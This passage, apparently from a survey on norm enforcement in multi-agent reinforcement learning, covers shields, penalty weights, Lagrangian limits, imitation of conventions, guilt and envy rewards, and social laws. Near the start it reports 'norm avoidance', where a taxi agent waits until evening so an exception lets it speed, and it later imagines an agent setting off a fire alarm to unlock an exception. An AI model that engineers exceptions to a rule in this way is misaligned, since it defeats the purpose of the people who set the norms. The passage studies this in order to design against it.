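Alcaraz's "Pinocchio" pipeline extends this approach to norms whose exceptions are in dispute. In the test, a taxi company and the police each supply a list of arguments. For a norm such as "do not stop on the road", the company might argue that taxis are exempt, and the police might reply that the exemption does not apply if there is a parking spot nearby. A program works out which arguments hold, and the agent receives a violation signal only if it broke a norm that still applies. After training, a company can remove its arguments from the system and keep them private.

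A single taxi learned for two million steps on a ten-by-ten grid under three norms, which forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Its final policy scored 77 out of a possible 79 without violating any of them. In a variant where waiting for a passenger carried no penalty, the taxi scored the maximum of 140.5, again without a violation.

The norm allowed the taxi to drive fast if it was running late with a passenger in the evening. So instead of collecting the passenger promptly, the taxi waited until evening and then sped. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it with people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns to get round the limits on going outside. Counting violations cannot detect it, because the agent does comply with the norm.

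The proposed remedy makes the agent track who caused an exception. An agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The agent first minimises violations, then minimises the cases where it benefits from an exception it caused, and only then maximises reward. Alcaraz tried this on six small examples, such as a tram that waits too long at a stop so that it is allowed to speed afterwards. Maximising reward alone produced the right behaviour in one example, the basic remedy in four, and two more elaborate versions in five and six. The elaborate versions require the designer to mark which states count as goals. All six examples are deterministic and Alcaraz designed them for this purpose, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the method would work for a taxi in real traffic.

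### Searching only among compliant policies

The methods so far judge one action at a time, but some norms concern what a whole policy is likely to lead to, such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.85 without first entering a hazard". Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write such norms in a probabilistic temporal logic, under an operator that means "the agent ought to see to it that". The reward still defines the task. For a home-care robot, the task could be to help someone with breakfast, a shower and medication as fast as possible, while the norm covers the order in which people expect these to happen.

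Their algorithm adapts policy improvement, a standard way to better a policy one state at a time:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the formula.
2. In each state, calculate for every possible action the probability of satisfying the formula from there. Discard the actions that fall below the threshold.
3. Switch to the most valuable of the remaining actions if that improves on the current one.
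4. Stop when a full pass through the states changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm ends at a compliant policy that no single permitted switch can improve. Such a policy may still be far from the best. In a test with four states, the algorithm found the best compliant policy, worth 71.05. In a test with six states, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although an exhaustive search found a compliant one worth 78.71. Occasional random switches helped it move past such policies, but with the hazard norm above, it reached the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

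The proof that the policy stays compliant also seems to have a gap, at least for the algorithm as printed. Step 2 applies the threshold in the state where the action changes, but the norm concerns the probability from the starting state. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an agent has a 0.5 chance of reaching a junction. If it gets there, it is certain to reach its goal, and otherwise it fails. Its overall chance of success is 0.5, so it complies. Switching to an action at the junction that succeeds half the time would pass the check there but lower the overall chance to 0.25. Recalculating the probability from the starting state after each switch would fix this.

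### What the guarantees depend on

Every guarantee in this section depends on the labels that connect the formula to the world, and a shield or a constrained search also depends on a model of how the world responds. Labels can fail in the learner as well as in the rule book. When Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, the theorem prover applied the new rule correctly, but the learner in the larger maze kept avoiding both because its inputs included the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour. Once it had a separate input for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

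Learning the model from experience raises a deeper problem. Makarova and Abbas cite a 2022 result by Yang, Littman and Carbin that reinforcement learning with general LTL objectives is intractable. Suppose the norm for the shared store is "the store never runs dry", and some way of drawing has a probability *p* of emptying it in each round. If *p* is zero, the agent complies for ever, but if *p* is one in a million, it will almost certainly break the norm at some point in an endless run. A thousand rounds of practice will nearly always look the same in both cases. No fixed amount of experience is enough, because a smaller *p* could still go undetected.

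Makarova and Abbas also take the result to mean that, for some LTL formulas, no reward given step by step guarantees that the reward-maximizing policy satisfies the formula. This is one reason to keep the norm separate from the reward.

The result applies to LTL in general, but it can be avoided by limiting the norm to a finite number of rounds. If the norm is "the store does not run dry in the next hundred rounds", a one-in-a-million risk per round adds up to about one in ten thousand, so an agent that overlooks it loses little. The restraining bolts of 2024 use a version of LTL for finite runs. Makarova and Abbas avoid the problem differently. Their algorithm is given the transition probabilities, so it calculates from them instead of having to learn them.

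Each of these experiments has only one learning agent. Pac-Man's ghosts move at random, and the taxi is alone on its grid. Makarova and Abbas treat any other agents as part of the environment's randomness. This is a serious limitation for norms because the other agents in a group learn too, so a model that was accurate when the designer checked it may soon be out of date.

Even with an accurate model, the group can do badly when every agent complies. Suppose each agent at the store has a perfect shield for the rule "give way to anyone who is waiting". If all five arrive together, they all wait, and nobody gets a unit even though the store is full. Or suppose the rule is "never take the last unit" and two units are left. If two agents check at the same moment, each shield allows its agent to draw because that draw alone would leave one unit. Both agents draw, and the store is empty. A single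 shield that examined all five agents' actions together would prevent this, but it would have to consider 32 combinations of drawing and waiting instead of two actions for each agent, and the number of combinations doubles with every agent added.

### A shield at the store

The rule against drawing twice in a round avoids both problems, since whether an agent may draw depends only on what that agent has already done. Its shield records whether each agent has drawn since the round began and, if so, removes "draw" from that agent's options. An unshielded learner would take the extra unit for the 3 it brings, but a shielded one waits, however much it has trained and however high its Q-value for drawing. Nobody has to set a penalty or watch for offenders. If all five agents have the shield, each gets its one unit and ends the round on 0 instead of −1.

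Suppose a fire starts next to the store, and the author of the rule never thought of fires. An agent that has already drawn could put it out with one more unit. The shield still removes that action, even if the agent has learned that putting out the fire is worth 100. The supervisor's fallback would not help, because it operates only when no action complies, and standing by while the fire spreads complies with every rule. An agent that puts compliance strictly first would also stand by. One that adds up reward and violations would draw if the 100 outweighed the penalty, but it could also break the rule for worse reasons.

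If the operator later adds an exception that depends on the fire alarm, an agent that can set off the alarm could gain 3 a round by doing so, much as the taxi gained by waiting for evening.

Alcaraz's pipeline offers another solution, which is to let a human operator mark a norm as on or off. The agent sees the mark as part of its state. To prepare the taxi for this, Alcaraz reimposed the speed limit during training with a probability of 10% when an exception would otherwise have lifted it, and the taxi learned to obey. The experiment only tested switching a prohibition on. At the store, someone would have to notice the fire in time and switch a prohibition off.

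## What happens when a norm is a soft term in what an agent optimises?

The shield at the store removed the only action that would have put out the fire, so the fire kept burning. A soft term leaves that action available but penalises it. The designer then has to decide how large the penalty for a breach should be, or find a method that sets it automatically.

### Four kinds of soft term

A soft term can change the agent's reward or its loss, which is the number that training reduces by adjusting the agent's parameters. Designers use four kinds:

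- A penalty for violations. The agent maximises r − w·v, where r is the task reward, v counts violations and w is the weight of each one.
- A reward for others' welfare or for moral conduct. The agent maximises r + w·m, where m could be the other agents' total reward or a score for how morally the agent acted.
- An imitation loss. Training minimises L − λ·Σ log π(s, a). L is the loss for the task itself, and the sum runs over observed pairs of a state *s* and the action *a* that someone took in it. π(s, a) is the probability that the learner would do the same, so the loss falls as the learner comes to resemble the agents it observed.
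- A logic-derived loss. Training minimises L + λ·C, where C measures how far the agent's behaviour is from making a formula true.

A penalty in the reward gives the agent a reason to avoid situations where it would end up breaking the norm, whereas a term in the loss only changes what it does once it is in a given situation.

Adding terms to a reward is called reward shaping. Its best-known form, potential-based shaping, cannot enforce a norm against a profitable act. It gives every state a score Φ and adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over a whole run, the scores cancel out except for that of the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The additions can therefore speed up learning, but they don't change the best policy. At the store, each agent's best policy is to overdraw, and the soft term is meant to change that.

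The logic-derived loss needs a formula that can be partly true. Song and Lee (2024), in *An Analysis under a Unified Formulation of Learning Algorithms with Output Constraints*, describe two ways to get one. The first is a soft logic, which replaces true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. For example, the rule "if an agent has drawn, it does not draw again" is true to degree 0.7 when the agent has certainly drawn and its policy would draw again with probability 0.3. C is then 0.3. Because C changes smoothly with the policy, training can reduce it step by step. The second is to sample actions from the policy, have a program check each one against the rule, and reinforce those that pass. Sampling takes more computation but works for any rule that a program can check. Soft logic handles some rules poorly, such as one that requires an output to contain exactly three times as many *b*s as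 the input.

Soft logics also assign different values to the same violation. Suppose that a faulty meter makes it only 80% certain that the agent has drawn. Under the standard definitions, the violation is then 0.1 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.125 in product logic and 0.3 in Gödel logic. None of these matches the actual chance of a breach, which is 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3). A designer who turns a formula into a loss therefore has to choose which logic to use, because the formula doesn't specify one.

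Song and Lee also compared ways to combine the two losses. Removing the part of each loss's gradient that conflicts with the other worked better than using a fixed λ or one that rises from zero. They tested only language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so it is unclear how well their results apply to agents that share an environment.

### What a fixed price permits

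An ordinary extra unit at the store is worth 3, so an agent complies when w exceeds 3. At w = 5, it leaves those units alone but still takes any unit worth more than 5, such as the one worth 100 that would put out the fire.

In this example, the best value for w is 4. When an agent takes an extra unit, the other four lose 4 in total, so at w = 4 it takes one exactly when it gains more than they lose. At w = 5, it would leave a unit worth 4.5, although taking it would gain the group 0.5. At w = 3.5, it would take a unit worth 3.8, and the group would lose 0.2. Economists use the same reasoning to set a tax on pollution.

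Letting an agent break a norm and take a penalty is useful, then, if the harm is limited and the designer knows roughly how large it is. It becomes a problem when either condition fails. In a drought, taking an extra unit might reduce each of the other agents' rewards by 20, and a penalty of 4 would permit serious damage. An agent whose work yields ten times as much reward as its neighbours' could overdraw in every round, and the penalty would not compensate the neighbours, because it reduces the offender's reward without adding to theirs. A soft penalty is also unsuitable for a norm such as "do not poison the water", because nobody would want the agent to weigh the benefits of breaking it against the penalty.

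The weight also has to be higher when detection is poor. If the meter detects only half of all violations, the expected penalty is w/2, and the agent complies only when w exceeds 6.

A very large w can make behaviour worse. An ideal learner behaves the same at w = 4 and w = 400 in ordinary rounds, but at 400 it lets the fire burn. Real learners can go wrong even without a fire. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026), teams of up to ten agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. With moderate weights on collisions (0.05 to 1), teams of three covered 70–82% of the landmarks at 93–99% safety. With weights of 5 or more, the agents moved erratically to escape every predicted collision, which could cause new collisions.

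Their agents learn the value of the task and the penalty for collisions separately and combine them only when they choose an action, much like Neufeld's Pac-Man. An operator can therefore change the weight on the penalty after training. In one example, action A has a task value of 10 and a constraint value of −5, while B has 9 and −1. The agent picks A when the weight is zero, but at 0.5 it picks B, which scores 8.5 to A's 7.5.

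### Letting the price adjust

To choose w, a designer has to know what a breach is worth to the agents, and that can change. In constrained learning the designer sets a limit instead, and the algorithm looks for the price. The problem is to maximise the expected reward J_R while keeping the expected cost J_C, such as the number of violations, at or below a limit d. The algorithm replaces it with a single quantity:

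J_R − β·(J_C − d)

Here β is the Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the price of a unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

β ← max(0, β + η·(C − d))

C is the cost the agents have just incurred, and η is the step size. The penalty weight rises while the agents exceed the limit, falls while they are below it, and never goes below zero.

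*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) showed that replacing a limit with a penalty of the right weight loses nothing, provided that the class of policies is general enough. But Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, point out that when each agent in a group chooses its actions separately, the best policy under the best penalty weight can still do worse than the best policy that respects the limit.

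Suppose the store's operator will accept an average of one violation per round, and the penalty for a violation starts at 0 and moves by 0.1 for every violation above or below that limit. At first all five agents overdraw, which is four violations too many, so the penalty rises by 0.4 a round. After eight rounds it reaches 3.2 and, if the agents respond immediately, they all stop. The penalty then falls by 0.1 a round until it reaches 2.9, when all five overdraw again and it jumps to 3.3. From then on they repeatedly hold back for four rounds and overdraw together in the fifth. This meets the operator's limit of one violation per round on average, but the operator probably didn't want all five violations to happen in the same round.

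Smaller steps and slower learners would reduce these swings. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a further penalty that reacts immediately to violations, to damp the swings. But single runs can still exceed a limit that applies only to the average across runs. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026), agents run a mobile network in which each base station has a fixed energy budget and each user a fixed number of switches between stations. Learned penalty weights alone could not guarantee that the agents would stay within these budgets, so after training the system also blocks any action that would exceed one. The weights then mainly affect how the agents spread the budget over time.

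A fixed weight stays the same when the agents' incentives change, whereas a multiplier adjusts to keep them within the limit. If extra units become worth 6 instead of 3, agents facing a fixed weight of 5 start to overdraw, but a multiplier rises to about 6 and restores the limit. A fixed weight is like a carbon tax, and a multiplier is like a cap on emissions. A fixed weight is better when more violations would mean that the agents have good new reasons to violate the norm, while a multiplier is better when the limit protects something that will fail if the agents exceed it, whatever their reasons.

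In a group, the designer also has to decide whether agents have their own multipliers or share one. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues warn that the team may break a shared limit if every agent adjusts its own multiplier independently. In their method, each agent keeps a multiplier, but all agents act on the average of these multipliers. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) avoids a central average by having agents repeatedly exchange values with their neighbours until they roughly agree. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses a single multiplier for the shared cost but, when updating the policies, divides that cost among the agents and the moments when they acted.

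### When the limit cannot be met

Proofs that these methods work usually assume that some policy keeps violations strictly below the limit. Without such a policy, the multiplier can keep rising indefinitely. Suppose a leaking pipe triggers the store's meter once in every hundred rounds, whatever the agents do, and the operator has set the limit to zero. Each false alarm then adds 0.1 to the multiplier, and nothing lowers it. After roughly 100,000 rounds, the penalty for a violation exceeds 100, and the agents let the fire burn. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prevent this by capping the multiplier, but once it reaches the cap, it is a fixed weight again.

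Shmueli and Shperberg tested an extremely strict limit. Their agents controlled eight soldiers against eight in the video game StarCraft, and the limit was zero casualties. If any enemy was left at the end, the surviving soldiers normally counted as lost too. The agents learned mostly in a simulator that they had themselves learned from experience. After 100,000 steps in the real game, the results over three runs were:

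| Price of a casualty | Average casualties | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned (0.54 by the end) | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

No version met the limit. When the penalty on casualties had a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat, so enemies always remained and all eight soldiers counted as lost, the worst possible score on the measure the penalty was supposed to improve. A weight of 1, which counts casualties and reward equally, did about as well as the learned weight or slightly better. Because the limit was zero, the learned weight could never fall, and longer training might well have pushed it past the useful range. In a variant that adjusted the weight faster, it reached 8.28 and the agents also won no battles.

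More lenient limits were also hard to meet. The method stayed within the limit in 5 of the 12 combinations of battle and limit that allowed some casualties. An older method without a simulator needed ten times as many steps to match this result.

Shmueli and Shperberg also construct a case in which no penalty, however large, makes the agent safe. If the agent's cost estimate does not register a particular unsafe action, raising the multiplier on that cost does not steer the agent away from the action, so the multiplier grows without bound while the policy stays unsafe. At the store, this would happen if the operator could see the stock running down but the agents' cost estimates never registered a second draw.

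### Copying a convention that already exists

Penalties and limits require someone to write down the norm, whereas an agent trained with an imitation loss can learn it from agents that already follow it. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) is the standard demonstration.

They started from a weakness of self-play, in which agents learn by practising with one another in simulation. Ten agents moved around a grid, gaining 1 for each goal they reached and losing 5 for each collision. Over 20 training runs, some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents did well within their own group, but an agent did badly when placed with nine from a group that drove on the other side. The reward favours neither side, so once one habit becomes more common early in training, each agent does best by following it.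 An agent therefore can't learn from more self-play which side is used by the group it is about to join.

Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore added the imitation loss to the usual loss for self-play, with λ = 1. (Their printed formula has a plus sign where the minus should be. Minimising it as printed would push the agent away from what it had observed.) They tried it on three tasks:

- In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each agent, were enough to put the newcomer on the correct side of the road. Imitating the same 20 observations without self-play did not produce a competent driver.
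- In a language game, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. This allows 6,840 possible codes (20 × 19 × 18), and partners that had trained separately could not understand each other. Imitation alone was enough to train a speaker, but a listener needed self-play as well.
- In a hunting game, two agents could each collect plants worth 1, or catch a stag together for 5 each. Self-play never produced stag hunters, since hunting is useless until the partner hunts too. With a moderate number of observations of hunters, learners often took up hunting.

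The effect of the observations is clearest in the hunting game. Each convention has a set of starting policies from which learning leads to it, and for stag hunting this set is very small. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that starting from the observed actions can only enlarge that set in a class of games where agents gain more from a convention the more closely others follow it.

However, forcing agents to match the data throughout training can keep them in an outcome that would otherwise be unstable. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that chooses the same. If one of them must always choose A, the group can get stuck with four agents on B and one on A, whereas an unconstrained agent would switch to B. In theory, the weight λ should therefore fade to zero during training, although a constant weight caused no visible problems in these experiments.

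This would not work for restraint at the store. Once λ had faded, a learner that had watched four restrained agents would find that an extra unit still brings 3, and would start taking it. A learner can identify a convention by watching others, but restraint also needs sanctions. Lerer and Peysakhovich limited their study to cases where nobody gains by deviating.

Later work has tried to use less data or extract more from it. In *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) added a third term for actions recorded without the situations that prompted them. For example, a visitor to England can see that cars keep left without knowing what each driver is looking at. A second network learns to distinguish the learner's actions from the recorded ones, and the learner trains to fool it. With this addition, as few as two complete observations improved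 the match with the existing convention. However, the extra term can mislead the learner if the recordings are unrepresentative. If they contain only one action, it pushes the learner to take only that action.

Another approach is to infer the prohibition itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes algorithms that first find the best unrestricted route to a goal, compare it with the route experts take, and mark as forbidden the places the experts avoid. They repeat this until the learner's route matches the experts' route. Different combinations of goals and prohibitions can explain the same behaviour, so these algorithms usually assume that the goal is known.

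*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* studied traffic again in 2026 with far more data, from 3,456 encounters in which one person steered a pedestrian and another a vehicle. The researchers derived their three principles by comparing good encounters with bad ones, and gave each a numerical measure. For example, they measured predictability by the uncertainty of a network that forecasts who will cross first. They then put the principles into a language model's instructions and trained a small, fast policy to copy the model's decisions. When paired with a person, this policy achieved a joint score nearly four times that of a version without the principles, and 43% higher than that of two humans.

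None of the policies trained only to imitate the human players did as well. The one trained on just the best encounters did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because it never learned to recover from a bad start. The researchers conclude that norms of this kind cannot be recovered by imitation and must be made explicit. This goes further than their evidence, because they compared their policy with imitation alone, which had also failed in most of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tests. Imitation combined with self-play might have done better.

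### Guilt, envy and moral rewards

A designer can also make an agent care about how the others fare. The best-known term of this kind comes from behavioural economics. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for learning agents. For five agents with rewards r₁ to r₅, agent *i* maximises

rᵢ − (α/4)·Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/4)·Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

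where both sums run over the other four agents. The α term, roughly envy, grows as others get ahead. The β term, roughly guilt, grows as the agent itself gets ahead. (This β has nothing to do with the multiplier above.)

At the store, an agent that takes an extra unit while the rest hold back gets 3 and leaves the others with −1. Its guilt is then 4β, so it complies if β is above 0.75. But suppose β is 0.8, α is zero, and one of the five agents feels no guilt and overdraws. Each of the others then gets −1 for holding back and 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4 for overdrawing, so all four overdraw too.

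Hughes and colleagues found the same weakness in much richer games. In one called Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Groups of five ordinary learners failed to keep up the cleaning, but in groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned regularly and the group collected many apples. Most of the group had to be guilty for this to work, because guilty agents are easy to exploit.

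Envy worked better in Harvest, where apples stop growing back once the agents have stripped a patch bare. In both games, an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to take away 50 from another. A single envious agent among five punished those that picked too much, and the apples lasted. It found lowering the reward of an agent ahead of it rewarding in itself, so it did the punishing that each of the others would rather leave to someone else. However, the group lost a huge share of its gains to these punishments. Envy did not help in Cleanup, where punishing idle agents does little to teach them to clean.

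Timing explains much of the benefit. Overpicking is rewarded at once and does its damage much later, so an ordinary learner struggles to connect the two. The guilt and envy signals arrive immediately, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed them. The design also relies on every agent seeing a running average of everyone else's rewards.

Moral rewards do not have to depend on comparisons. A utilitarian agent, which maximises the group's total reward, never overdraws at the store, because each extra unit lowers the total by 1 whatever the others do. Economists have also proposed *homo moralis*, which gives some weight κ to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does, and the rest to its own actual payoff. Each agent gets −1 if everyone overdraws and 0 if everyone holds back, so for *homo moralis* overdrawing is worth 3(1 − κ) − κ more than holding back. It therefore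 complies when κ is above 0.75, whatever the others do. But because they hold back even when others overdraw, a utilitarian or a *homo moralis* with κ above 0.75 ends every round on −4 among four selfish agents.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used *homo moralis* to fine-tune GPT-4o. The researchers calculated the best moves for a selfish player and for a moral one in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves after the other, and trained the model on these moves as correct answers. The moral utility function therefore provided examples for the model to imitate rather than a reward, and these examples assumed fixed beliefs about how the other player would behave. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports earlier findings that moral training can make language models more cooperative but also easier for selfish agents to exploit, as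 the arithmetic in the store example would suggest.

### Dispositions or norms?

One could object that soft terms give individual agents good dispositions without giving the group a norm. If someone deleted the penalty from one agent's reward at the store, that agent would start to overdraw, and the other four would have no reason to respond and might not even be able to notice. Five agents that each avoid overdrawing for a private reason share only a habit, like people who all brush their teeth in the morning. Even envy does not specifically target breaches. In a smaller experiment by Hughes and colleagues, an agent that started with fewer apples than its neighbour could press a button to destroy the neighbour's. Envious agents pressed it, although the neighbour had done nothing wrong and pressing it gained them no apples.

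The reply is that norms among people also rest on individual dispositions, such as a readiness to resent cheats, and that one agent's disposition can change which actions benefit another. The four ordinary learners in Harvest had no soft term, and no designer had told them how many apples were too many. They held back because the fifth agent fined them for overpicking, which is the kind of consequence a norm requires.

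I find the objection convincing against penalties, guilt and utilitarian rewards, which work without any reaction from the group. It is weaker against envy, but one agent that fines whoever is ahead is closer to acting on a personal grudge than to enforcing a shared standard. None of these terms refers to what the group itself disapproves of. The Classifier Norm Model has one that does, a small reward for sanctioning the same behaviour that others sanction.

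## How do rules imposed by the system work?

An imposed norm applies to every agent in the system, including agents that somebody else programmed, whereas a soft term shapes one agent from the inside. The oldest formal version of an imposed norm is the social law, a set of restrictions that a designer fixes in advance. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers a Stanford project that planned to put about 100 mobile robots in one building, where members of the department would program them individually. Nobody could write a single program for all the robots, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might do little else. A law such as "keep to the right" avoids both problems, because each programmer can count on it without knowing how the other robots work.

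### One-way streets for robots

A constraint consists of an action and the condition under which it is forbidden. A social law is a set of constraints. The rule at the store is the pair (draw, "this agent has already drawn in this round").

To judge a law, the designer picks focal states, the situations agents may need to start from or reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, each agent has a legal plan that is certain to take it from the first to the second, whatever the other agents do within the law. At the store, the focal states could be "needs a unit" and "has its unit". A ban on all drawing is not useful, because it leaves an agent no way to get its unit. Having no law isn't useful either, because the other agents may empty the store first.

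Shoham and Tennenholtz designed traffic laws for robots on a grid of *n* by *n* squares. Each robot moves one square per time step, and two robots collide if they are on the same square. Traffic Law 1 suits robots that cannot sense one another. It keeps them all moving around a fixed loop, which goes up the rightmost column and then snakes back down through all the remaining squares. They can't collide because they all move one square along the loop at the same time. But the loop has n² squares, so on a grid 100 squares wide, a robot needs 9,999 steps to reach the square just behind it. The law also determines every move, so the robot's programmer has nothing to decide.

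Traffic Law 2 leaves much more freedom but assumes more about the robots. Each must detect others one square away, and their number may grow only in proportion to √n, which means something like ten robots on the 100-square grid. The law resembles a city's one-way system:

- Roads divide the grid into blocks 2m squares wide. Neighbouring roads run in opposite directions, and a robot may turn only a small fixed number of times before it leaves the roads.
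- At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
- A robot enters a block at a fixed point, waits for a little over 2n steps, and then crosses to a fixed exit path in a set number of steps. Robots therefore stay in the order in which they entered.

A trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid now takes t + 2n + o(n) steps, where o(n) is a delay that becomes negligible relative to *n* as the grid grows. If t = n, the trip takes about three times as long as it would if the robot were alone. The relative delay is greater for shorter trips. With n = 100, a 10-step trip takes at least 210 steps, nearly all of them spent waiting.

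The wait uses little energy, because a stationary robot can switch off its engine. If robots can also restart quickly enough that the first move after a stop takes 1.5 steps, the designer can drop the wait, and trips take only about 1.5 times as long as on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that better acceleration might be worth more than sophisticated communication between robots.

### Why useful laws are hard to find

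People devised these traffic laws by hand. Finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete, which means a program can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. With just 30 possible bans, there are more than a billion candidate laws.

The problem is hard because bans interact. A left turn is reliable only if the law holds back oncoming cars, but the same ban may remove a move that another car needs. To prove the result, Shoham and Tennenholtz build a well-known hard puzzle into such a system. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "x or y or not-z", is true. In their system, an agent has to advance from one clause to the next by taking an action named after one of the clause's terms. The action "x" works only if the law bans "not-x", and "not-x" works only if the law bans "x". A law therefore gets the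 agent to the end exactly when its bans solve the puzzle.

Some restrictions make the search polynomial, meaning that its running time grows only as a power of the number of states, N. If each state has at most about log N transitions out of it, the search is polynomial under three further conditions: the number of focal states is fixed, every plan passes through a predictable sequence of states, and no plan is longer than about log N / log log N steps. Relaxing any of these three conditions makes the problem NP-complete again. Another way to make the search tractable is to build agents from nearly separate components, such as a position and an arm, when each has few states and only a few laws affect it.

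Later work has made laws more expressive but no easier to find. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) lets the condition for a ban refer to what agents can bring about, and finding a law remains NP-complete. A slow search is tolerable if the designer runs it once, before the agents start work, but less so if the system keeps changing.

### Choosing among useful laws

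Several laws may be useful, and some forbid more than they need to. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, call a useful law minimal if no other useful law has only a part of its bans. They illustrate this with robots on a circular track of stations. "Always move clockwise" prevents collisions and gets every robot to every station, but no robot can ever stop. Their minimal law always allows a clockwise move and has two bans:

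- A robot may not stay put if another is directly behind it.
- It may not move backwards unless the two stations behind it are both free.

This still prevents every collision, because a robot with another behind it has to move on. Removing either ban would let robots collide unless the designer added another ban.

A minimal law works better when circumstances change because it leaves agents options that the designer saw no use for. If a robot later has to stop for unloading, it can do so whenever nobody is right behind it, without any change to the law. But the minimal law requires robots to see two stations away, so they need better hardware than they would under "Always move clockwise", which even blind robots can follow. Minimal laws are also hard to compute. Even deciding whether a designer can safely lift a particular ban is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

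Bans also cause the agents losses, and only the agents know how large these are. Suppose the store's operator needs one of the five to stay away for a day, and they would lose 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 by doing so. If the operator chooses the lowest bidder and pays it what it asked for, each agent has a reason to exaggerate. An auction can remove that reason by paying the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid instead. The agent that would lose 2 then receives 3 whether it asks for 2 or 2.5, so it gains nothing by lying, and if it asks for 4, it isn't chosen and receives nothing.

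Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, design an auction for whole laws, which may restrict many actions of many agents. The auction picks the law with the highest expected value to the designer after payments, and agents do best by reporting their costs truthfully. The method assumes that every ban costs a given agent the same amount and that everyone knows how likely different costs are. The payments make the restrictions worth accepting, but the operator still has to make sure that paid agents don't take the banned actions.

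### Laws for agents that obey only when it pays

Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that all agents obey, and they listed rogue agents as an open problem. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, asked which laws agents would still follow without that assumption. His agents judge each action by its worst possible outcome. A law is stable if it guarantees each agent a certain payoff and no forbidden action has a better worst case, as long as the other agent obeys.

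A law can be stable in cases where no convention is. Suppose two agents choose among investments A, B, C and D, and each earns 1 if both stick to A and B. If a convention tells the first agent to choose A, the second can earn 2 by deviating to D. If it tells the first agent to choose B, the second can earn 2 by deviating to C. The law "do not use C or D" is stable because it leaves the first agent free to choose A or B, so the second doesn't know which it will face. Deviating would earn the second agent 0 if it guessed wrong, so it obeys the law and earns a safe 1.

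This depends heavily on the agents being cautious. If the second agent learns that the first picks A 60% of the time, it can earn 1.2 on average by playing D, and an ordinary reinforcement learner would switch to D. Some games have no stable law even when the agents are cautious. Finding a stable law is NP-complete in general, but it takes polynomial time if one agent has very few strategies compared with the other.

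At the shared store, an agent gets 3 more by taking an extra unit than by holding back, whatever the others do. A law that forbids taking it is therefore unstable, because each agent gains by breaking it. The only stable law requires everyone to take the extra unit, which leaves each agent with −1. Choosing different bans doesn't help, so the operator has to make the extra unit unavailable or make taking it unprofitable.

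### Valves and fines

Regimentation makes breaking a rule impossible. For example, a water valve might not open for an agent that has already drawn its share. Like a shield, this needs no fines, but it would also stop an agent that needed more water to put out a fire.

Imposed rules can also control only what an agent does. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* points out that if a norm concerns a physical state, a system can block commands that would violate the norm but cannot make the violation impossible. The valve can stop anyone from drawing twice, but it cannot guarantee that the store never runs dry, because a pipe may leak.

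Enforcement leaves the tap open. If the operator inspects with probability *q* and charges a fine *F*, an overdrawing agent gains 3 and loses qF on average. It stops when qF exceeds 3:

| Chance of inspection | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fine must exceed | 3 | 6 | 15 | 60 |

Rare inspections with large fines can save the operator money, since inspections cost money and fines that deter are seldom paid, but only if agents can pay the fines. An agent with only 10 to lose can't pay 15, so the operator has to inspect it in more than 30% of rounds. Rare inspections may also fail to deter agents that learn from experience. At q = 0.2, an agent that tries overdrawing for five rounds has a 33% chance of never being inspected, and it may learn that overdrawing carries no penalty.

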